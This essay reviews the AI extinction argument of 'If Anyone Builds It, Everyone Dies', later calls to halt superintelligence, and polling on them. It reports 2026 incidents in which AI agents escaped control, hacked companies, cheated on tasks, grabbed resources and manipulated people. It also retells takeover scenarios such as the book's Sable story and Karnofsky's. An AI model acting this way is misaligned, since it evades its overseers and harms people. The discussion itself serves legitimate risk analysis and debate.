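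The comparison between training an AI and natural selection is probably the most criticised in the book. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals. Unlike natural selection, breeders have a purpose. They can look at each generation, choose what to select for and change course, as developers can when they see a model behave badly. Breeding turned wolves into dogs, most of which are friendly to people. But it also produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe, and nobody has yet bred an animal that could outwit its breeder.

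An older essay, Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, addresses a related idea, that AI might abruptly outgrow its training as humans outgrew theirs. Pope explains the human leap by an oddity of evolution. Each brain learned an enormous amount during its life, but nearly all of it was lost at death. Once people could pass on a useful amount of knowledge to their successors, human ability rose sharply. AI developers put most of their computing power into training a single large model and keep what it learns, so they have no comparable leap to stumble on. If Pope is right, the human case gives little reason to expect a sudden break between how a model behaves in training and how it behaves later, though it doesn't rule one out.

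Yudkowsky and Soares can give up part of the evolution analogy and keep the premise. By Mowshowitz's account, they argue that things go badly even without surprises like those evolution produced, because developers can specify only an approximation of what they want in training. Even if training instilled that target perfectly, a capable enough system that pursued it with full efficiency would almost always bring about a bad outcome. This version doesn't rely on the ice cream example, but it does assume that the system pursues its target with full efficiency, which is again a claim about very advanced minds.

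### Whether present models count as evidence

Many critics think the behaviour of real models is now better evidence than analogy. In "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treat the book as the nearest thing to a canonical case for doom and complain that it offers little evidence. Their charge of unfalsifiability is serious. Models today mostly do what people ask, and if that doesn't count against the theory because they are too weak to do otherwise, it is hard to say what observation could count against it before the predicted extinction.

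*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) looks back at how the book had aged a year after publication. It describes how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. Groups of OpenAI's agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. In a similar incident at Anthropic, AI agents manipulated people. No one had asked for this behavior, and companies with large safety teams had trained the models.

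These incidents make it much harder to say that present methods reliably produce obedient systems. They are weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want, because cheating on a task is still a way of pursuing the task. If misbehaviour in 2026 supports the premise, the far larger number of tasks that models completed honestly should count somewhat against it.

The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in the reading list for its video *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, includes an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that asks how human-like an AI's motivations must be for it to be safe. They may not need to be very human-like. A system with strange tastes could still be safe if it dependably refused to seize power, and training it to refuse would mean instilling less than the whole of human values. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the refusal is only one more drive, and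 that nobody can verify that it would hold once the system could win. The disagreement is therefore about how reliably a refusal trained in situations where seizing power would fail would hold in situations where it would succeed.

### A reason to displace people

The third premise doesn't require the AI to hate anybody. People use land, energy and materials that a superintelligence could use for something else. They might also start a nuclear war or build a rival superintelligence. Keeping them alive would limit how much energy the AI could generate, because waste heat would eventually make the Earth too hot for them. Mowshowitz stresses that human deaths would be a side effect. People might be fairly useful for some of the AI's goals, but they would almost never be the best way to achieve them.

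This premise relies on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If greater intelligence brought better values with it, the premise would fail. In a blog post with the same title as the book, the computer scientist Aaronson called the thesis one of the crucial underpinnings of the case and announced a public debate with Soares about it. He also urged readers to move towards the authors' views, saying that the two had seen further ahead than he had.

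Transformer's *Book Review* raises a simpler objection. Humans are far more intelligent than monkeys and could use the monkeys' forests for other purposes, yet they keep monkeys around. The reviewer thinks the book has no compelling explanation for this.

The example of humans and monkeys supports both sides. People have cleared a great deal of forest, and the remaining monkeys survive partly because some people care about them. That care is quite weak, but it has been enough for many species. A superintelligence would need to give up very little to leave humanity a small share of one planet, so even a faint preference for keeping people alive might save them. The extinction argument therefore requires that training leave a superintelligence without even that faint preference. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers that a preference for living, free people is one very specific value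 among all those a mind could have, and that training would be unlikely to produce it by chance. But models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so whether they acquire this preference may not be a matter of chance.

### The ability to do it, and the story of Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also has to show that the AI would win. A chess player facing Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it, and the book argues that people should expect the same of a contest with a superintelligence. Bensinger and colleagues add that human ability is not a ceiling. They write that in about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest, and that one of these programs, AlphaGo Zero, started from nothing and reached that level in three days.

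But chess and Go have fixed rules and no hidden pieces, and a program can play millions of practice games in a day. Taking over the world involves factories, laboratories and other people, all of which are slow. In a review for Lawfare, Jakub Kraus lists three questions that the book does not settle, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

The middle third of the book is a story meant to make an AI's success easier to imagine, though Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer it as a forecast. An AI called Sable, running as many instances at once, escapes its developer's control, gathers resources and eventually ends human life. Sable repeatedly tries several tactics of which one works, and many of its plans fail even where success seems likely. The story is intended to show that an AI could win under unfavourable conditions, so that readers who reject one detail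 don't feel entitled to reject the rest.

Mowshowitz identifies three assumptions in the story that a sceptic can reasonably doubt. They are that the instances cooperate towards a shared goal, that Sable gets well ahead of every other AI, and that nobody realises what is happening in time to organise a response. He also reports the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that the story reads like science fiction and relies too much on one technique, in which an AI becomes much more capable by running many lines of thought in parallel. Mowshowitz answers that Google DeepMind was already selling something similar soon after the authors wrote the story.

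The events of 2026 bear on all three of Sable's hard steps. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI's agents formed coordinated groups that debated, appointed leaders and accepted sacrifices. That is much more cooperation than most readers would have found believable in 2025. OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that things had been worse. But no group of agents gained a lasting lead over other AI systems. People found out about the groups, and the groups ended, though new ones replaced some of them. The first step therefore looks easy now, the second remains as uncertain as it was, and the third looks easier than it did.

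The second step is also the one Zuckerberg wants to block by giving everybody an agent of comparable power. Mowshowitz agrees that the story would be different if Sable had rivals. This doesn't reassure him, because he expects competition between superintelligences to put people under more pressure and sees no likely outcome that is good for them.

### The first critical attempt

Engineers normally make new technology safe by learning from its failures. The book's fourth premise is that this won't work for superintelligence, because the first failure that matters would leave nobody alive to learn from it. The book compares a superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch. It uses the Chernobyl disaster to identify features that leave a system little room for error: fast processes, narrow margins, feedback loops and complications.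 It also draws on computer security to argue that a capable opponent will search through billions of possibilities for the one in which the defences fail.

Developers can and do experiment on weaker systems first. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that these experiments are a poor guide to how a system capable of defeating its makers would behave. A weaker system might behave well because it has good aims or because it has no better option, and the second reason would not apply to a system that could defeat its makers.

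The main objection is that there will be no single leap. If ability grows gradually, as Altman expects when he recommends releasing successive versions, developers will meet each problem in a mild form before a deadly one. They will also have better tools by then, including AI systems that help to check other AI systems. Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports a similar view from a commenter called Buck, who expects important differences between today's world and the one in which somebody builds superintelligence. Buck thought the first two parts of the book were the best general explanation of the risk from misaligned AI, but said that the book ignored critical counterarguments and that he would tell people to skip the third part. Kraus raises a similar question about what will happen before the first superhuman system.

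In *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier attributes the book's weakness to its authors' history. She finds the book less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing, and says that they don't fully explain their premises and are persistently unable to update their priors. They did much of that earlier writing before anyone had language models to experiment on.

Yudkowsky, Soares and their allies reply that a gradual path still leads to a first critical attempt, because however slowly ability grows, some system will be the first that could win if it tried. The argument also doesn't depend on a sudden intelligence explosion. In Sable's story, the explosion comes only after people have lost control. The philosopher Will MacAskill wrote a short critical review, and one of the book's defenders read him as saying that all would be well as long as AI kept to its present trends. In the comments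 on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill denied holding this view.

How much gradual progress helps depends on how closely the last system that people could stop resembles the first one they couldn't. If the two are nearly alike and their faults are visible, lessons from the earlier system should apply to the later one. But if a system behaves well because it can tell that it would lose, small steps won't expose the fault before it is too late. The 2026 incidents partly support the gradualists, because the agents misbehaved while they were still weak enough to stop, and investigators could later study what they had done. But companies then trained more capable systems, so the value of these warnings depends on whether anyone can use them to fix the problem.

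Gradual development also involves more than one critical attempt. Suppose each new generation of AI capable of defeating humanity has a constant 5% chance of being fatally misaligned. Humanity's chance of surviving ten such generations is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Gradual development is safe only if developers learn to reduce the risk per generation faster than new generations arrive.

### Where the argument needs superhuman ability

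Some of these premises are true or false regardless of how powerful the AI is, but others depend entirely on whether it could defeat the people who would oppose it.

| Step | Does it need ability far above human level? | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is grown | No | The same claim about present models |
| Training does not fix its wants | Partly, since abler systems pursue goals harder | Systems that sometimes pursue the wrong thing |
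| It would displace people | For the motive, no; for the ability, yes | A conflict that people would probably win |
| Alignment must work the first time | Yes | Failures that people can study and repair |
| No one should build it | Yes | A case for care, testing and limits on use |

Without superhuman ability, the argument describes a serious but familiar problem in which companies sell machines that they do not fully understand and that sometimes do harm. Mowshowitz accepts this. He is "mostly relaxed" about deepfakes and lost jobs, though they may be ugly, because people can respond afterwards. He thinks society can probably muddle through anything AI does short of superintelligence. Other writers make a different argument, that weaker systems could lead to catastrophe by slower routes.

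The argument is less clear than the definitions suggest about how far above human level the AI has to be. Sable takes control before its abilities grow explosively, mostly by being fast, numerous and well coordinated, so it is closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to a single genius. The AI and all its copies need only be able to beat everybody who would resist them, including any AI systems on the defenders' side. That could take less than full superintelligence if the defenders are slow and disorganised, or much more if they have good AI of their own.

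### From the premises to a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide stop to large-scale development of general AI, with possible exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The book's online supplement includes a draft treaty. They would not accept leaving the work to a careful group instead. MIRI (2025) considered on its blog a single international project under tight controls, with all other frontier development banned, and judged that by far the most likely outcome was still that everyone dies.

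*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the builders' safety plans to an alchemist's plans for turning lead into gold. The plans include making the AI submissive, making it care about truth, and having AI solve the alignment problem, which was OpenAI's plan in 2023. The comparison is unkind, but Leike and Sutskever had themselves said that nobody knew how to control a superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz concedes more to the developers on competition. He thinks a pause by one country or company alone would not help, and that going first might be the least bad option for somebody who truly had no way to stop the others. He would still prefer that everybody agree not to build superintelligence.

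If a reader gives each of the first four premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.8^4, or about 41%. That is well short of the certainty in the title, but it is still far more risk than most people would accept for any benefit. A reader can therefore have considerable doubt about the premises and still accept the recommendation. Mowshowitz adds "probably" to the claim that everyone dies and reaches much the same conclusion.

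The reply to MacAskill's review argues that optimists also need several things to go right together, and that it is hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them, which leaves at least a 10% chance that a race to superintelligence ruins the world. MacAskill answered that a 10% chance of ruin was neither what the book argued for nor what he was arguing against. He said someone could believe that the risk is 10% and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he knew of nobody who did. He favoured trying many measures at once and thought that Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to relying on a single one.

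MacAskill has a point. If the risk is 95%, a halt hardly needs comparing with the alternatives, but if it is 10%, supporters of a halt have to show that it would reduce the risk by more than research, monitoring and slower development would, and that governments could maintain it. The book puts much less effort into this than into showing that the danger is extreme. Steven Levy, writing in Wired, found the book's remedies less plausible than the idea of software killing everyone, though he could not be sure that the authors were wrong.

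### Reception

Little, Brown published the book on 16 September 2025. It ranked seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction on the New York Times lists dated 5 October. People inside and outside the usual AI safety circles endorsed it. The physicist Max Tegmark, who belongs to those circles, called it the most important book of the decade. The security expert Bruce Schneier found it sober and highly readable, and Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, said the issue demanded attention. The actor Stephen Fry wanted every political and corporate leader to read it.

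Newspapers and magazines disagreed sharply about the book. The New Yorker listed it among the year's best books. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual, and Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that it failed to make an evidence-based scientific case. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, wrote in the Times Literary Supplement that the situation was worrying, but not nearly as much as the book suggested.

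The book cites leaded petrol and Chernobyl as dangers that people ignored. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) countered with predictions of disaster that failed, including Yudkowsky's own prediction that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer added that a serial doom-monger can still be right. A bad forecasting record is a good reason to discount the authors' confidence, but it doesn't affect whether their premises are true.

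The argument was still attracting attention a year later. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published Soares's *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, with a sceptical piece by the technology critic Paris Marx to follow the next day. Zeteo's editor explained that several AI researchers and executives had expressed growing concern in the previous week that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

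The book attracted admirers who otherwise have little in common. Yudkowsky and colleagues list the television host Whoopi Goldberg, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among them. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a congressional hearing, recommended it, and said that the AI companies were not really focused on the issue it raised.

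## Public calls to halt or slow superintelligence

Others had called for a halt before Yudkowsky and Soares did. Five public appeals between March 2023 and July 2026 drew most of the attention, and they differ mainly in what they would stop.

| Appeal | What it would stop or slow | For how long | Who backed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Researchers and public figures |
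| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Nothing named | Not applicable | Researchers and the heads of leading developers |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | Researchers, politicians, clergy, celebrities and the general public |
| AI 2040: Plan A, July 2026 | Progress past an agreed ceiling | Superintelligence delayed from 2030 to 2040 | Six authors at a nonprofit |
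| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Nothing yet, but it requests tools for slowing automated AI development | Whenever a slowdown proves necessary | More than 1,300 employees of AI companies |

### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading developer paused. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, though Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company among them, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*.

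The threshold was easy to understand because people could try GPT-4. But a company that agreed would have had to stop work on its next model immediately, while any rival that refused caught up. The threshold also soon became outdated as ordinary commercial models passed it.

The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, asked for much less that May. Its one-sentence statement called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no measures. TIME reported that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and hundreds of other researchers. The three lab heads had not signed the earlier letter, which called for a halt to their next training runs.

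### The Statement on Superintelligence

The institute's second appeal, launched on 22 October 2025, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) covered the launch that morning. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now carries the date 27 March 2026, which is not when the statement came out.

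The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on its *Statement on Superintelligence* by that evening, and the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 soon afterwards. By July 2026 the statement had at least 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The list is more notable for its mix of signatories than for its length. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed, along with five Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Religious signatories included evangelical leaders and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Richard Branson, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Meghan and the musician will.i.am drew most of the headlines. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had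 all signed the May 2023 statement, did not sign this one.

The statement's signatories would struggle to agree on a policy for existing AI. A trade unionist may want to protect jobs from it, while a retired admiral may want the armed forces to use more of it. Nobody yet sells, uses or works for superintelligence, so they can oppose it without giving up these aims. They also need to share only one of the concerns in the statement's short preface, which range from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to national security and extinction.

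The wording also lets people with different views of superintelligence sign, because it says the prohibition should not end before two conditions hold but doesn't commit anybody to ending it afterwards. Bengio's comment on signing was about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he seems to expect that people will build it eventually. Stephen Fry called it "a frontier too far", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore thought it completely unnecessary.

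Some of the statement's supporters may agree on the word "superintelligence" but mean different things by it. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt said that when big technology companies talk about superintelligence, they mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertising. Those complaints are about products already on sale, which the statement does not address. The organisers also defined the term in two ways. Hardin's press release describes AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the preface describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is a much higher bar and much closer to Bostrom's definition.

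The statement deliberately leaves present products alone. Hardin writes that the signatories do not want to slow AI down and would rather see controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. This removes the most obvious reason for an ordinary user to refuse to sign. It also means that the statement sets no date for any company to stop doing anything, so a developer can keep training larger models as long as it can argue that the next one won't be superintelligent.

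### Plan A

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario of what it would like to happen instead. *AI 2040* describes its plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of its six authors, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*.

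The plan contains the machinery that the October statement lacks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains roughly how it would work:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is feasible because only a few companies can design them and only a few factories can make them.
2. They trace the existing chips, mostly through sales records and the enormous power use of large data centres, and move them to licensed sites that both sides can inspect. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
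3. Companies go on training models at those sites, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human minds. Vast numbers of these AIs, locked in guarded data centres, work on how to align anything smarter.
5. Superintelligence follows in about 2040, or much later if the problem turns out to be harder.

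Alexander gives three main reasons not to wait longer. First, treaties collapse. New START, the nuclear arms agreement between the United States and Russia, broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026. Second, a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips from inspectors might achieve its own intelligence explosion after more than ten years, even though the inspected sites would have about 66 times as many chips. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous system, and inspectors could no longer find everyone able to do so.

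Even under Plan A's slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That growth is far faster than the doubling every two and a half years that Cotra used to define transformative AI. Plan A would therefore forbid superintelligence for a decade while permitting, and even encouraging, transformative AI. A ban on transformative AI would rule out most of what Plan A is meant to achieve.

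They drew criticism from both sides. Semafor reported complaints from people who want faster AI, and Kokotajlo told the publication, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In the comments on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a reader objected that controlling chips won't help if researchers publish a learning algorithm so efficient that it needs very few of them. He wanted legal limits on sharing research. A co-author replied that such limits would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if there were political will. The co-author added that the document's stricter option, Plan S, might be better than Plan A.

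Another commenter asked what would keep the deal in force once both governments had such an algorithm and could each run it in secret. The critic mostly answered that the deal would buy time. Any plan based on counting chips has this weakness, and it gets worse as the algorithms improve.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies, employees of the leading AI developers published a letter of their own. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day. A copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. A few days later, Willison gave the total as 1,324.

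This time, senior people at the companies signed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment. Sutskever also signed. The list was for employees of frontier developers, so it did not include the bishops and broadcasters who had signed the previous October.

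The letter is about automated AI development, in which AI systems do more of the work of designing their successors. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace this development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Zvi supported the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and read it the same way, as preparation for coordinating later.

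Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people had to slow the race in order to survive. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

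The letter is weaker evidence of a staff revolt than the number of names suggests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. But the letter does show that people at competing companies, some of them very senior, wanted a way to slow down together and believed none existed.

Automated development is in some ways a better target for limits than superintelligence because it is already happening and outsiders could measure it. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and an inspector could check that figure and track it each month. Nobody can measure how far a company is from superintelligence in the same way. But automation also speeds up safety research. SiliconANGLE mentions a Claude-powered agent that Anthropic built to study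 how weaker systems can supervise stronger ones, and a poorly designed limit could stop that work too.

The Future of Life Institute has moved in the same direction. On 24 September, Aguirre welcomed calls for pacing but said the situation required practical solutions (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). Four days later, the institute's policy director demanded that companies immediately limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI (Brakel, *We must pressure AI companies*, 2026). The institute's October 2025 statement had addressed superintelligence itself but not the process of developing it.

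Other campaigns have left the word "superintelligence" out of their main demand. In Team Human's *#TeamHuman* pledge, online creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers ask for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The pledge is about AI in general, so it is broader than the October statement and would affect products that people already use.

### What the polls measured

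The Future of Life Institute released a poll with its October statement. For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The institute publicised three of the results, which it explains in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025):

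- 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable.
- 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, and 12% opposed strong regulation.
- 5% wanted the technology developed "as quickly as possible".

The 64% includes about 30% of the sample who said superhuman AI should never be developed and about 34% who would accept it once it was shown to be safe.

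Max Tegmark, the institute's president, used the 5% figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result. Bryson Gillette classed 16% of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI, including people who would leave it to normal business processes. Another 16% were ambiguous. People who are content for companies to develop superhuman AI in the ordinary way haven't rejected a race, since ordinary business competition is roughly a race.

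Support for unrestricted development also depends on how pollsters ask about it. In a poll that had people rate several approaches separately, 39% of daily AI users and 52% of those who work in AI supported unrestricted development. Respondents could support more than one approach. 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, regulated development, so at least 37% supported both.

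Polls by other organisations in 2026 found similar worries but less support for a complete stop. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, and 82% agreed with the statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards. An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

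Only a few polls asked directly about a ban on superintelligence. One found that 68% of voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that combines a pause on AI with such a ban (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). At the end of October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that just over half of voters in another poll, by Bryson Gillette, opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

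### Whether the wording drives the answers

Public support for a ban can depend heavily on the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between pairs of policies, they preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. The institute concluded that many of those who chose the ban did so to reject the unregulated option.

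The ban in that question is closer to the 2023 pause letter than to the October statement, because it would stop the next model, whereas the statement would stop only superintelligence. The answers therefore don't refute the statement. A voter can consistently want safety standards for ordinary AI and a prohibition on superintelligence, and many seem to, since 82% want control demonstrated first.

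Including arguments in the question seems to matter less. In April 2023, YouGov found 58% support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development when the question included no arguments, 61% when it included the supporters' argument, and 60% when it included arguments from both sides.

Experiments that change the name of the technology are rarer. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports that researchers in an older American survey asked different people about "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", and that the choice of term did not change the answers. But those are familiar words for much the same thing, so the result is weak evidence on whether "superintelligence" frightens people more than "advanced AI" does.

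The closest evidence is in the October 2025 poll, which asked about both "Expert-level AI" and "Superhuman AI". People did respond to the difference, mostly by more often rejecting superhuman AI outright. The share who said never rose from 17% for expert-level AI to 30% for superhuman AI, while the share who would wait for proof of safety fell from 40% to about 34%.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because respondents first read a different description of each kind of AI. In these descriptions, expert-level AI performed as well as skilled human experts, and critics warned of "significant risks". Superhuman AI could "outmaneuver human organizations" and design better AI, and critics warned of "extreme risks". Respondents also read that many researchers thought the step from one to the other might take only months or weeks. A fair test would give two groups the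 same description and change only the label. The poll did not use the word "superintelligence" in either description, although its definition of superhuman AI matches the standard definition of superintelligence.

### Objections to a prohibition

The October statement doesn't specify what share of scientists would count as a consensus, what share of the public would count as strong buy-in, or who would decide whether these conditions had been met. If the 30% who told Bryson Gillette "never" keep to that answer, support cannot rise above 70%, however safe the technology becomes. According to the Center for AI Safety, critics including the policy writer Dean Ball complained that the statement gave no details on how a moratorium would work and that one would be very hard to carry out. Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details.

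Alexander's reply is reasonable for a petition, and Plan A, which he helped to write, supplied many of the details nine months later. Russell went further and said that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a request for adequate safety measures. That is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition", but he is right in the sense that people don't usually call it a ban on medicine when a new drug can't be sold until trials show that it is safe.

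The comparison with medicine fails when it comes to evidence. A drug company can test a small dose on a few volunteers, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that tests on weaker AI reveal little about a system that could defeat its makers. A scientist who agrees with them may never join a consensus that superintelligence is safe, so for that scientist the prohibition would be permanent in practice. Plan A is meant to address this by stopping AI development at the level of the best humans and using those AIs to find better evidence, but this will satisfy only people who trust the AIs' research.

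The second objection is that a ban has to work everywhere. OpenAI's leaders said in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime. Supporters of a ban answer that training a frontier model needs huge numbers of specialised chips, so inspectors can monitor the chips without monitoring everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes tracking chips and limiting the size of training runs while leaving today's applications available. This is a good answer for the next several years, but governments could not act on it immediately. The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier said that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier development deliberately, and Alexander thought that the monitoring technology for Plan A would not be ready for another year or two.

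Many American developers and officials also fear that slowing down would hand the lead to China. The organisers reply that they want China to slow down too. Plan A assumes that China would agree partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. But by the same reasoning, a tie would be a bad deal for the United States unless its leaders came to believe that the race was more dangerous than losing their advantage. Slowing down would also put a great deal of money at risk. Axios estimated in July that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. Kokotajlo knew that the politics were unfavourable, but told Axios it was still good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

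## Whether the argument for catastrophe needs superintelligence

A prohibition on superintelligence is enough to prevent catastrophe only if no weaker AI can cause one. Some people who are as worried as the campaigners think weaker AI could, through the number of systems, their uses or their place in the economy. Their argument doesn't require any one system to be far cleverer than people.

### Three arguments that assume less

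In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argued that AIs with roughly human abilities could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone on Earth. Training a model takes much more computing power than running it. The company that trained the first human-level AI could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one, until there were billions of them. If they worked together against humanity, they could recruit human allies, acquire property where nobody could switch them off, and develop weapons. Karnofsky deferred the question of why AIs would turn against humanity.

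Amodei fears what he calls powerful AI, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies, each much faster than a person. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats the definition and compares such a system to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes his warning that this country may pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. Such a system might pursue aims of its own, help a small group make a biological weapon, or help a government set up a worldwide dictatorship. Even if it did none of these things, it could put a great many people out of work.

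*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI ever attacked people or disobeyed its owner. Companies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will need people less and have less reason to look after them. For example, a state that taxes AI companies instead of wages can more easily ignore its citizens. Voting and consumer choice would weaken too, and each loss would make the next harder to resist, because people with economic power influence politics and culture.

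| | Yudkowsky and Soares | Karnofsky | Amodei | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability assumed | Enough to defeat everyone who resists | About human level, in huge numbers | Above Nobel level in most fields, in millions of copies | Enough to replace people cheaply in most roles |
| How people lose control | AI takes over in pursuit of its own aims | AIs join forces and outnumber people | AI rebels, or somebody uses it to kill or seize power | Institutions stop needing people |
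| Warning | Possibly none that reveals the danger | Scattered incidents, then a sudden move | Misbehaviour in tests and attempts at misuse | Years of declining human influence |
| Remedy | A worldwide halt | None proposed in the 2022 essay | Safety research, limited rules and export controls | Protecting people's influence over institutions |

### How much ability each argument needs

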